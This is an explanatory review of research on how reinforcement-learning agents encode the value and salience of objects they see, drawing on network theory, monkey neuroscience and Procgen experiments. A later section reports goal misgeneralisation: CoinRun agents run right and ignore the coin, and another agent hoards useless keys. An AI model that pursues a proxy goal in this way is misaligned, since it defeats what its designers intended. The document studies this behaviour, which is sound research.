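# How reinforcement-learning agents represent the value and salience of the objects they see

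## What it means for an agent to encode an object's importance

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns to increase its total future reward. Many agents see the environment as an image whose contents are unlabelled. A coin, a trap and a patch of wallpaper all arrive as coloured pixels, and only their consequences distinguish them. Yet a trained agent approaches some objects, avoids others and ignores the rest, so its network must process them differently. Researchers want to know where in the network this difference arises and what form it takes.

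For example, an agent in a small maze might earn 10 points for touching a blue key and 2 for touching a red one, with either touch ending the game. After enough practice, the agent walks to the blue key unless the red one is much nearer. This shows that the blue key matters more to the agent, but not how the network stores that difference. Some part of the network may respond only to blue keys, or one part may respond to any key, but more strongly to the better one. Or the visual part may register both colours in the same way, and only the last few weights make the agent move towards the blue key.

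### Reward, return and value

The standard definitions, as Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give them, start from the reward $r_t$, the number that the agent receives at step $t$. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. The state value $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

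With $\gamma = 0.9$, a blue key that gives 10 points five steps from now is worth $10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.9. A red key one step away is worth 1.8, so the agent should go for the blue key, and the state value is 5.9. The red key becomes the better choice only when the blue key is at least 16 steps farther away than the red one.

Many agents have two outputs, an actor that gives the policy and a critic that estimates the state value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between playing with the current policy and making several passes of updates over that play. The updates make actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic's estimate. PPO's objective gives no further credit for raising or lowering an action's probability once the change exceeds a set fraction, commonly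 20 per cent. Instead of using a separate actor, the deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q$ for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration.

### From pixels to action

Most of the agents in this research process game frames with a convolutional network. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 12,288 numbers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the frame. At each position, it multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative result with zero. One filter's responses across all positions form a feature map, or channel. Since the filter is the same everywhere, a channel that responds to blue keys is active wherever a blue key appears, and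 the active region moves with the key.

Later layers apply the same operation to the channels of earlier layers, so their filters can detect larger and more complex patterns. The final layers, called the readout, turn visual features into action probabilities and value estimates.

Most of the studies use a network from IMPALA, a training system that DeepMind published in 2018. The network has three blocks. Each block contains a convolution, a pooling step that halves the height and width of the grid, and two residual units, each of which adds the output of two more convolutions to its input. The network has 15 convolutional layers in total. In the standard size, a 64-by-64 frame becomes an 8-by-8 grid with 32 channels, or 2,048 numbers. These go into a layer of 256 units, which feeds both the actor and the critic. Some researchers use the same design with several times as many channels.

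The actor and critic therefore share all the visual layers. Schulman and colleagues explain that, with shared layers, the training loss has to combine the policy objective with the critic's squared error. This trains the visual features both to help choose actions and to help predict the return. A feature that appears to store an object's value might serve either purpose.

Because a ReLU's output cannot fall below zero, a channel that rests at zero cannot represent a good object with positive activation and a bad one with negative activation. The network has to encode the sign in separate channels or in the readout's weights. The sums inside IMPALA's residual units come before the next ReLU and can be negative, so any claim about an activation has to state where in the unit the researcher measured it.

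The games often come from Procgen, a set of sixteen that OpenAI released in 2019. A program generates each level from a random seed. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese; in Heist, keys open locks of the same colour; and in CoinRun, a figure runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Because the agent constantly faces new levels, recognising objects helps it much more than memorising routes.

### Value, salience and attention

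Several quantities go by the name of importance, and a measurement of one easily passes for evidence about another.

Object value is how much future reward the agent stands to gain or lose through an object. It is positive for the blue key and negative for a pit that takes away 10 points. State value describes the whole situation. It rises from 5.9 to 8.1 as the agent moves from five steps away from the blue key to two, although the key still gives 10 points. The red key adds nothing to the state value as long as the agent goes for the blue one, but it would still give 2 points to an agent that touched it. A channel that grows steadily more active as the agent approaches the blue key may therefore be tracking the agent's progress and carry no information about the key itself.

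Visual salience is how much an object's appearance stands out. If the game's designer doubles the red key's size and makes it a brighter red, its visual salience rises but its point value stays the same. Motivational salience is how much an object matters to the agent, whether good or bad. It has no sign, so the blue key and the pit have about the same amount. In *Dopamine in motivational control*, Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010) based a theory of dopamine neurons on the distinction between value and motivational salience. They proposed that one type of neuron signals value, since rewarding events excite it and aversive events inhibit it, and that another type signals motivational salience, since both kinds of event excite it.

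According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, researchers heavily contest dopamine's role in aversive salience, and some attribute the fast responses to punishments to the physical intensity of the stimulus. Whoever is right about dopamine, an experimenter can test for value and motivational salience in a network by showing it something good, something neutral and something bad. A value signal is highest for the good object and lowest for the bad one, while a motivational salience signal is higher for both than for the neutral object. *Updating dopamine reward signals* adds a further kind of salience, that of novel or surprising events. This complicates work on agents because an analyst who pastes an unfamiliar object into a maze may get a strong response for that reason alone.

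Attention is a process that favours some inputs over others for further processing. In people, physically striking objects attract attention even when they are irrelevant to the task, and so do objects that share a feature with the current target. *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* reports that physically striking objects attract more attention when they also have learned value. The IMPALA network has no separate mechanism for attention, so in its case "attention" can only describe the effect of favouring some inputs over others.

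A saliency map shows an analyst which parts of the input affect a chosen output. Despite its name, it measures neither visual nor motivational salience. A dull grey key can be the brightest thing in the map, even when a garish decoration doesn't show up at all.

### Five candidate codes

If the designer raises the red key's value from 2 points to 10 without changing its appearance, the effect on the network depends on how the network encodes the key.

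In a dedicated-channel code, separate channels represent separate objects, so the active channels show that an object is, for example, a key. The key's value may be encoded in how strongly its channels respond or in the weights used to read them.

In a shared-magnitude code, the same channels respond to both keys, and the level of activation distinguishes the keys. Let $f_c$ be the response of channel $c$ to the red key at its old value, and let $v$ be the key's new value. Under a multiplicative gain, the new response is $g(v)\,f_c$, where $g(v)$ is the same for all the channels involved. Under an additive offset, it is $f_c + h(v)$, where $h(v)$ is the same for each channel. In a space with one axis per channel, a gain lengthens the activation vector without changing its direction, whereas an offset usually changes the direction.

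A priority map is a spatial map of activation that peaks wherever there is an object worth visiting. The height of each peak depends on the object's value, and the map does not represent what kind of object it is.

The remaining candidate is a readout-only code. In this case, the visual layers encode the objects and their locations, such as a red key in one place and a blue key in another, but not their value. Only the weights of the last layers assign value.

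For a concrete case, let the red key drive three channels at 4, 2 and 0 before the change.

| Code | The three channels after the change | What else should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated channels | Only channels specific to the red key change, if any do | Silencing them stops the pursuit of red keys and spares that of blue keys |
| Multiplicative gain (factor 1.5) | 6, 3, 0 | Ratios between channels stay the same |
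| Additive offset (plus 1) | 5, 3, 1 | A silent channel becomes active |
| Priority map | A map channel rises at the key's location | A different object of equal worth gives an equal peak |
| Readout-only | 4, 2, 0 | Only later weights differ |

An agent can combine these codes. For example, a gain can act on dedicated channels, and a priority map can form in the late layers of a network whose early layers do not encode importance.

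Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish a gain in the visual layers from a change in the readout. If the critic computes its estimate as $b + \sum_c w_c f_c$, then multiplying every response $f_c$ by 1.5 gives exactly the same estimate as multiplying every weight $w_c$ by 1.5, so the agent would behave the same way in either case.

Changing only an object's value is also hard. A network without memory computes its activations from only the current image and its weights, so one of these must change for the activations to change. Retraining the agent with new points changes the weights and may change what each channel encodes. Adding a cue to the game, such as a floor colour that marks which key gives a reward, changes the image. Only an agent with memory can have different activations for the same image and weights, because its activations also depend on what happened earlier.

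Researchers use several tools to study an agent's hidden activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity, such as the points a key is worth, from those activations. Attribution assigns each input or hidden feature a share of the output it helped produce. In an intervention, researchers change hidden activations during a run and observe the agent's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few active features, in the hope that each feature will have a clearer meaning than a single channel.

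If red objects are always worth 2 points and blue objects are always worth 10, a probe can decode the points from a layer that encodes only colour. A successful probe is therefore not evidence against the possibility that the agent computes an object's value only at the readout.

### Where the idea of a gain comes from

The idea that importance might act like a volume control comes from recordings in the visual cortex of monkeys. McAdams and Maunsell (1999), in *Effects of Attention on Orientation-Tuning Functions of Single Neurons*, recorded from 262 neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, in two monkeys. They showed a striped patch in the part of the visual field that the neuron responded to, and a coloured patch elsewhere. In some blocks of trials the monkey had to judge the orientation of the stripes, and in others the colour of the coloured patch. The stimuli were the same in both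 tasks, so any difference in the neuron's response had to come from what the monkey was attending to.

For each neuron, they measured the response to twelve orientations and fitted a bell-shaped tuning curve. Attention to the stripes raised the height of the curve by a median of 26 per cent but had no systematic effect on its width or preferred orientation. When the responses were averaged over all the cells, plotting attended against unattended responses gave a straight line with a slope of 1.32, the pattern a gain produces. The neurons' activity without a stimulus did not change systematically, so the scaling applied only to the response evoked by the stimulus.

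The near-perfect line describes a population average. Only 20 per cent of the 197 neurons with well-fitted curves individually showed a significant change in height. The two tasks also differed in both the place and the feature to attend to, so McAdams and Maunsell could not tell which difference caused the effect. In *Feature-based attention influences motion processing gain in macaque visual cortex*, Treue and Martínez Trujillo (1999) found that attention to a feature produced a gain in neurons that respond to the direction of motion, without narrowing their tuning.

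Attention also has effects other than pure gain. *Optimal attentional modulation of a neural population* collects studies in which attention narrowed tuning, raised the baseline or moved a neuron's preferred location. In *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1*, attention raised both the height and the baseline of tuning curves in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Models with multiplicative and additive attention terms best described most cells, which is a good reason to keep the additive offset as a candidate for artificial agents.

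These findings concern attention. McAdams and Maunsell gave their monkeys juice in both tasks and did not set out to vary the value of a stimulus. Later studies also examined reward. In *A unified selection signal for attention and reward in primary visual cortex*, Stănişor, van der Togt and colleagues (2013) found that the reward value of a stimulus predicted activity in V1, and that the neurons most affected by value were also the most affected by attention. In *A unified signal of attentional control*, Coubard (2014) doubted that the design could distinguish the effects of reward from those of attention.

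In people, attention and learned value influence each other. In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) had 25 participants choose among stimuli that each combined a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these categories predicted reward at a time. The researchers measured attention with eye tracking and brain scans. On 61 per cent of trials, participants attended most to the category containing the feature with the highest learned value. For 21 of the 25 participants, the model that best predicted their choices used attention to weight both the choice and the learning that followed.

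Reward can suppress neural activity as well as increase it, as the title of *Reward-Related Suppression of Neural Activity in Macaque Visual Area V4* indicates. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* reviews work which found that associating a stimulus with reward sharpens its representation. If that means narrower tuning, gain alone cannot produce it. *Value-driven attentional capture enhances distractor representations in early visual cortex* reports that responses to irrelevant objects in human visual areas V2 and V3 varied with the objects' reward history precisely at the objects' locations, which is at least compatible with a priority map.

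In *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making*, Jahn, Markov and colleagues (2024) studied a later stage of the path from vision to action. Two monkeys had to find out by trial and error which colour currently brought the most reward. In prefrontal and parietal cortex, the neural representation of the target colour shifted towards colours that had brought more reward than expected. The same regions converted the colours on the screen into a representation of value that worked the same way whichever colour was the target. A brain can evidently hold more than one of the candidate codes, at different stages of processing.

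Artificial agents can reproduce this pattern more easily than the mechanism behind it. The monkey's brain changed a neuron's gain between blocks of trials, even though the images were identical, presumably through signals from other areas. A plain IMPALA agent has no such signals, so if it has a gain for the blue key, training has set that gain in the filter weights, and it stays fixed until someone trains the network again.

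## What reward training should do to visual features

In a plain IMPALA agent, only training can put a gain into the filter weights, so it helps to work out beforehand whether we should expect it to. Nobody has an exact theory of how such an agent learns. However, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives exactly how weights change during training in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU between them. Its equations give a definite prediction for a network that only has to learn what objects are worth.

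### A network that learns only values

The following example leaves out most of what an agent does. It has no actions or images, and the network receives each object's value $v_i$ directly as its training target.

The network sees one object at a time. The input for object $i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position $i$. A first layer of weights $W$ turns this input into a hidden response $h_i$, which plays the part of the visual features and is simply column $i$ of $W$. A readout vector $a$ then gives the value estimate $a \cdot h_i$. Training reduces the squared error

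$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i - a \cdot h_i)^2$$

by gradient descent. If the steps are very small, the weights change as follows:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = (v_i - a \cdot h_i)\,a, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \sum_i (v_i - a \cdot h_i)\,h_i$$

In the first equation, the error on object $i$ moves the hidden response to that object along $a$, which is the same for every object. If all the weights start close to zero, the responses therefore end up on nearly the same line, with those to more valuable objects further along it.

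How far the features move depends on how training splits the change between the two layers, since doubling the features and halving the readout would give the same estimates. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes the quantity $WW^\top - aa^\top$. If this quantity is zero at the start, which we call a balanced start, then $WW^\top = aa^\top$ throughout training, so every column of $W$ must lie along $a$. Let $r$ be the unit vector in that direction and write $h_i = c_i r$. Balance then means that $\sum_i c_i^2 = \|a\|^2$.

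At the end of training the estimates are correct, so $\|a\|\,c_i = v_i$ for every object. Squaring both sides and summing over the objects gives $\|a\|^4 = \|v\|^2$, where $\|v\|$ is the length of the list of values. The readout therefore has length $\sqrt{\|v\|}$, and

$$h_i = \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\|v\|}}\; r$$

If two objects are worth 3 and 4, the length of $v$ is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, and the readout's length is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The hidden responses are 1.34 and 1.79, and multiplying them by the readout's length gives 3 and 4. Small weights that are only roughly balanced give roughly the same answer.

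This is an extreme case of a shared-magnitude code with a multiplicative gain. Two objects of equal value produce identical responses, so nothing after the hidden layer could tell them apart, and a worthless object produces no response.

Suppose the first object's value rises from 3 to 8 and the network is retrained from small initial weights. The response to that object rises to 2.67, but the response to the other falls from 1.79 to 1.34, although it is still worth 4. This happens because the length of $v$ has grown, so the readout supplies more of the estimate. A weaker response in one of two separately trained networks therefore doesn't show that the object has a lower value there. Doubling all the values multiplies every response by only 1.41.

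### More outputs and more layers

Saxe and colleagues analyze networks with any number of outputs. They use a standard decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets into independent modes, each with a strength $s$ and its own direction in the hidden layer. If the weights start small and balanced across the two layers, each layer ends up carrying the mode with strength $\sqrt{s}$, and learning it takes time roughly proportional to $1/s$. *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, describes such networks as learning the correlation matrix mode by mode. A network whose only output is value has one mode, with strength $\|v\|$.

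If the same network also has to produce $+1$ for the first object and $-1$ for the second, there are two modes, with strengths of about 5.0 and 1.4. The features then differ between the objects along a second direction, which takes about three and a half times as long to learn because its mode is weaker. So if an agent has to treat two objects differently for some reason other than their value, its features should encode which object is which.

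Adding linear layers does not change the basic result. The balance holds between every pair of neighbouring linear layers, so responses in the ratio 3 to 4 would already appear in the first hidden layer. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reviews earlier work in which depth biased linear networks towards low-rank solutions, which use few independent directions. Finding the ratio so early in a convolutional network would be surprising, because its first filters detect edges and colours that many objects share.

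How much of this carries over to nonlinear networks has to be tested by experiment. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with tanh units, which flatten large responses, on 32 orthogonal input patterns. It learned the modes at close to the times given by the linear formula. They expected the agreement between the network and the formula to depend on the problem.

### Where the prediction fails

The derivation needs small initial weights. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) explain in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* that a network with large initial weights enters the "lazy regime", in which its hidden units barely move during training. Suppose each of the two objects starts with its own hidden unit, which responds to it at a strength of 10, and the readout starts at zero. The readout weights soon reach 0.3 and 0.4, which makes the estimates correct,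 and training stops. By then the responses have changed by less than 0.01. The result is a readout-only code, even though the objective and values are the same ones that produced the gain.

Du and colleagues point out that common initialisation schemes give different layers similar total size. This is weaker than the balance in the derivation, because a large random $W$ can match the readout in total size and still have columns that point in all directions. Their theorem also assumes infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent, so it does not cover Adam, an optimiser used to train many agents, which scales the step for each weight separately.

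A linear network responds to an object worth $-3$ as it does to one worth 3, but with the sign reversed. Hidden ReLU units can't do this because their outputs are never negative. Boursier and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden ReLU layer, orthogonal inputs and small, balanced initial weights fits positive targets before negative ones. While the weights are still tiny, the hidden units turn towards a few directions. One group of units then grows until the network fits all the positive targets, while the others stay small. Afterwards, a second group grows until the network fits the negative targets.

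The earlier calculation applies within each group. For objects worth 3, 4 and $-5$, the positive group responds to the first two at 1.34 and 1.79, and the negative group responds to the third at 2.24. Good and bad objects therefore activate different units, and the readout carries the sign. Anyone who averaged activation over all the units would see it rise with both good and bad outcomes and would take it for motivational salience. Boursier and colleagues call their setting restrictive, and the vectors representing objects in a game are hardly orthogonal, since a red key and a blue key, for example, share a shape.

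A policy requires less information than a value estimate. An actor usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, which don't change if the same number is added to every score. Scores of 3 and 4 for walking to two objects therefore give the same behaviour as scores of $-0.5$ and $0.5$. If the linear network learned the second pair, its responses would have opposite signs, $-0.59$ and $0.59$, even though both objects are worth having. An actor isn't trained to fit fixed targets like these scores, so the example only shows how much information about value a policy can leave out. An actor and a critic can even learn different proxy goals.

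Until training is finished, responses are also biased towards frequent objects. The equations of Saxe and colleagues sum over training examples, so an object's early influence is its value multiplied by the number of times it appears. If the object worth 3 appears 80 times and the object worth 4 appears 20 times, the products are 240 and 80, so the early response to the less valuable object is about three times as strong. The ratio approaches 3 to 4 only as the errors shrink. In an agent, the bias may reinforce itself, because an agent that begins to prefer an object will meet it more often.

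Finally, a critic in a game learns to predict state value. Even if every other assumption held, the features would scale with state value, and only indirectly with the value of any one object.

### Removing the reward

The most direct check is to change the reward, train again and look at the features. Liu, Zhang and Ballard (2018), in *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a game called Catch. A one-pixel ball falls down a black-and-white screen of 20 by 20 pixels, and the agent moves a three-pixel-wide paddle along the bottom row. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The agent gets 1 point at the end if it catches the ball and nothing otherwise.

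Liu and colleagues trained a DQN with two convolutional layers, the second of which produces 64 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, and averaged those channels into a single picture. After normal training, the picture showed a spot for the ball and a blurred bar for the paddle. The paddle became much fainter when they set the discount factor to zero, and disappeared when they set the reward to zero. They concluded that the feature maps represent visual input and reward jointly, and that the maps' intensity varies with reward.

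The disappearance fits the linear prediction that an object without value gets no response. It is harder to reconcile with a lazy network, whose random filters should still respond to a paddle after training. But for this comparison, Liu and colleagues show only single pictures, without measurements or repeated runs. They also don't show an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the paddle's response the rewarded training added and how much the unrewarded training removed.

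The zero-discount result has more than one possible explanation. Reward comes only on the last step, so with a discount factor of zero, the correct action values are zero on every earlier step. The paddle's position affects the correct values on only one step in 20, and its representation may have faded because informative examples were rare. The fixed test images also showed the ball in the top left corner, as at the start of an episode. If the comparison used those images, their correct action values were zero wherever the paddle was, and the fading could reflect state value.

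Averaging over 64 channels also hides how individual channels respond, so a fainter paddle could mean that all the channels respond less or that a few paddle channels have stopped responding. The agent controls the paddle, so the paddle's brightness is weak evidence of how a network ranks two objects that the agent could collect.

### Removing the value output

In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) kept the reward but removed the part of the network that learns from it. Their agent had a convolutional encoder that fed two small networks, one that estimated action values and one that predicted the encoder's future output. They simulated an experiment by Poort and colleagues in which mice ran along a virtual corridor. The corridor's walls changed to either vertical stripes, which led to a reward, or angled stripes, which did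 not.

After training, units in the early layers of the encoder distinguished the two patterns better, and a larger proportion of them preferred the rewarded one. Fang and Stachenfeld describe this increase as small but statistically significant ($t = -12.43$). A version without the value network showed no significant change ($t = -0.24$, $p = 0.40$). That version received the same stripes as input, so the shift came from value learning, not from vertical stripes being easier for the encoder to detect.

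The contrast between the two versions should carry more weight than the size of the test statistic, because Fang and Stachenfeld pooled units from 15 experiments in their breakdown of selectivity, and units from one network are not independent. Several codes could also produce a change in the number of units with a preference. A gain on existing responses could push more units over the threshold for preferring vertical stripes, and so could new channels dedicated to those stripes.

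Another of their experiments bears on the linear network's extreme code. In an 8 by 8 grid with a hidden reward, they compared agents that learned only from reward with agents that also learned to predict. The reward-only agents had more completely silent units in the encoder's output, and their representations of different places stayed more alike. They still learned the task when the encoder's output was large enough. The silent units and similar representations fit the theory, since value alone requires few distinctions, although units can also be silent for other reasons.

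### Learning values or learning actions

DQN learns action values, while PPO trains its policy directly. If the objective shapes the features, the two algorithms should produce different features even when the agents behave equally well. Halvagal, Lee and Chung tested this in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026). They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO in a labyrinth with six successive forks before the goal, which was worth 1 point. Both networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and both learned to reach the goal consistently.

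Halvagal and colleagues then compared the hidden activations for pairs of positions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors match in direction. Some pairs were equivalent by the symmetry of the maze, such as two dead-end branches where the agent faces the same problem with the moves relabelled. In this maze, equivalent positions also have the same value. Other pairs shared a best action. DQN gave similar activations to equivalent positions and much less similar ones to positions that only shared a best action, while PPO did the reverse.

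The two groupings overlap little, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the contrast. Of all pairs, 2.4 per cent were equivalent and 30 per cent shared a best action. Among the equivalent pairs, 62 per cent also shared a best action, which explains some of the action similarity in DQN. But only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared a best action were equivalent, so the overlap can't explain PPO's pattern.

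DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, since DQN learns from stored experience while PPO learns from play with its current policy. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third algorithm, deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from play with its current policy. In a smaller maze, with additional rewards for getting closer to the goal, its features resembled DQN's, so the difference between DQN's and PPO's features more likely comes from their objectives than from how they collect data.

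This result complicates most of the research on object value. The agents in that research use PPO with visual layers shared by the actor and the critic, as did the PPO network in the labyrinth. That network's critic trained the shared layers to predict value, but the features still mainly represented the best actions, and the critic's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's. The linear prediction is for a network that learns values, so it should hold less well in PPO agents. How much less will depend on the game and the weight of the critic's loss.

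The pattern was weaker in Pong and in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task. In Pong, Halvagal and colleagues compared frames with their mirror images and found that DQN's activations were only slightly more similar for these pairs than for random ones. PPO's activations grouped frames by action only near the end of the network, most strongly in the actor's own layers. In Cartpole, both algorithms grouped states by action, but only DQN's activations were also more similar for mirrored states.

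None of this tests for a gain. Halvagal and colleagues subtracted the average activation before computing the cosine, and cosine ignores length. In the example with values 3 and 4, the responses 1.34 and 1.79 have a cosine of 1, but subtracting their mean makes them point in opposite directions, with a cosine of $-1$. The measure shows which situations a network groups together, not whether a better object gets a stronger version of the same response. Halvagal and colleagues note that they used only this measure and have no formal theory of which symmetries an algorithm will produce. Their labyrinth also has a single goal, so they could not compare objects of different worth.

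### What actors and critics extract

A more direct way to separate the two influences is to give the actor and the critic separate visual networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, using Procgen with PPO and two related algorithms. They illustrate why the two might need different features with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. A perfect actor only has to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject, while a perfect critic has to represent how many parts remain, because the expected return depends on that number. The critic's most compact features don't show whether the current part is defective, so a good policy couldn't be based on them alone.

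To see whether real agents divide the work in this way, Garcin and colleagues estimated mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. For PPO, they report the change relative to a network with common visual layers:

| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The state value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive frames | +23% | −48% |
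| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

The specialisation is clear in the lower three rows, where the actor's features contain more information about actions and the critic's contain more about how the game unfolds and which level it is. Agents with separate networks also scored higher than agents with shared layers and four times as many parameters.

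State value is the exception. Information about it increased in the actor's features almost as much as in the critic's, although errors in the value estimate no longer trained the actor. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data. PPO judges actions against the critic's estimates, so the critic affects which behaviour the agent learns and hence which frames it sees. With separate networks, the frames contained more information about value, while the fraction of it that the actor's features captured did not change significantly.

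Information about value can also come from recognising the level. Some levels offer more reward than others, so a network that has memorised its training levels can predict the return without assessing any objects. Garcin and colleagues proved that adding this level-specific value information to the features also adds information about the level's identity, which they link to worse performance on new levels. Their measurements cover only state value and do not show whether the features encode it as a direction, as a magnitude or in a few dedicated channels. A probe could read value more accurately from one actor than from another only because the first had played through more informative frames.

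## Measuring what the agent prefers

Testing whether an activation encodes an object's value requires a separate measure of that value. The points that the game's code assigns to the object show only what training rewarded. The agent may have learned to pursue something else that happened to go along with the reward, and a channel that tracks the points may then have nothing to do with its choices. It is therefore safer to find out what the agent chooses before looking inside its network.

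### Agents that pursue the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the rewarded one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. The paper uses "failure of capability" for cases where an agent merely gets stuck or dies.

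The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun. In the training levels, the coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent in levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running right had earned the same reward as going to the coin, so the reward did not train the agent to prefer the coin.

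An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. To estimate how many, Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent hit an invisible coin. It missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so it was not completely indifferent to coins. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent misgeneralised far less often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that goal misgeneralisation also occurs in randomly generated grid worlds, and that training methods based on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, make agents more robust to it.

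In another of their games, the points each object gives are a misleading guide to its value. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and had positive object value because it led to a reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The surplus keys had no value, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Someone who had labeled keys worthless because they give no points would probably dismiss a strong response to them as noise.

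### The actor and the critic can disagree

In these agents, the actor and the critic share a convolutional network. To check what the CoinRun critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues averaged its value estimates over 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

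They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stayed there or come back. Instead, each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

The actor and critic can disagree about the area beyond the wall. PPO uses the critic to train the actor, but the agent doesn't use the critic to choose actions. No training level had anything in that area, so a disagreement about it never reduced the agent's reward. "What the agent values" can therefore refer to the actor's preferences or the critic's estimates. Choices measure the actor's preferences, and a channel that follows the critic's estimate may have no influence on those choices.

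### What a choice can and cannot reveal

The simplest test of preference is to offer the agent two objects and see which one it reaches first. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line was in the way. Its choices seemed to depend more on colour than on shape.

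In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to find out why. They noticed that the original game shrinks its images from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent sees them. This made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so part of the apparent preference for gems could have come from the agent not seeing the line. They redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and their first agent still preferred the yellow gem.

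They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. A yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green channels of the image, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the green channel will also respond to a green line, while one that relies on the red channel will choose the gem. In mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Much of the preference for colour over shape therefore depended on which channel each agent used.

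Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often an agent chooses an object by accident. In a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treated choosing an object 80 per cent of the time as a full preference. The same baseline can distinguish avoidance from indifference, because an agent that touches a visible object much less often than an invisible one is probably avoiding it.

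### Scores from pairwise choices

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences on a larger scale. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 grids in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that did not reach it gave a reward of −0.1. There were 12 possible goals, each a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring.

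They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue second goals because these would only have repeated the red cases, since red and blue each occupy a single part of the image. This gave 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 in total.

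For the tests, Brown and Young added green as a fourth colour, and the circle and hollow diamond as new shapes. These additions bring the total to 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarised these results by giving each object a score $s$, separately for each agent, such that

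$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two objects have equal scores, the agent chooses each half the time. When their scores differ by 1, it chooses the higher-scoring object 73 per cent of the time, and when they differ by 2, it does so 88 per cent of the time. Brown and Young set the score for reaching neither object to zero, so a negative score means that the agent is more likely to run out of time than to reach the object.

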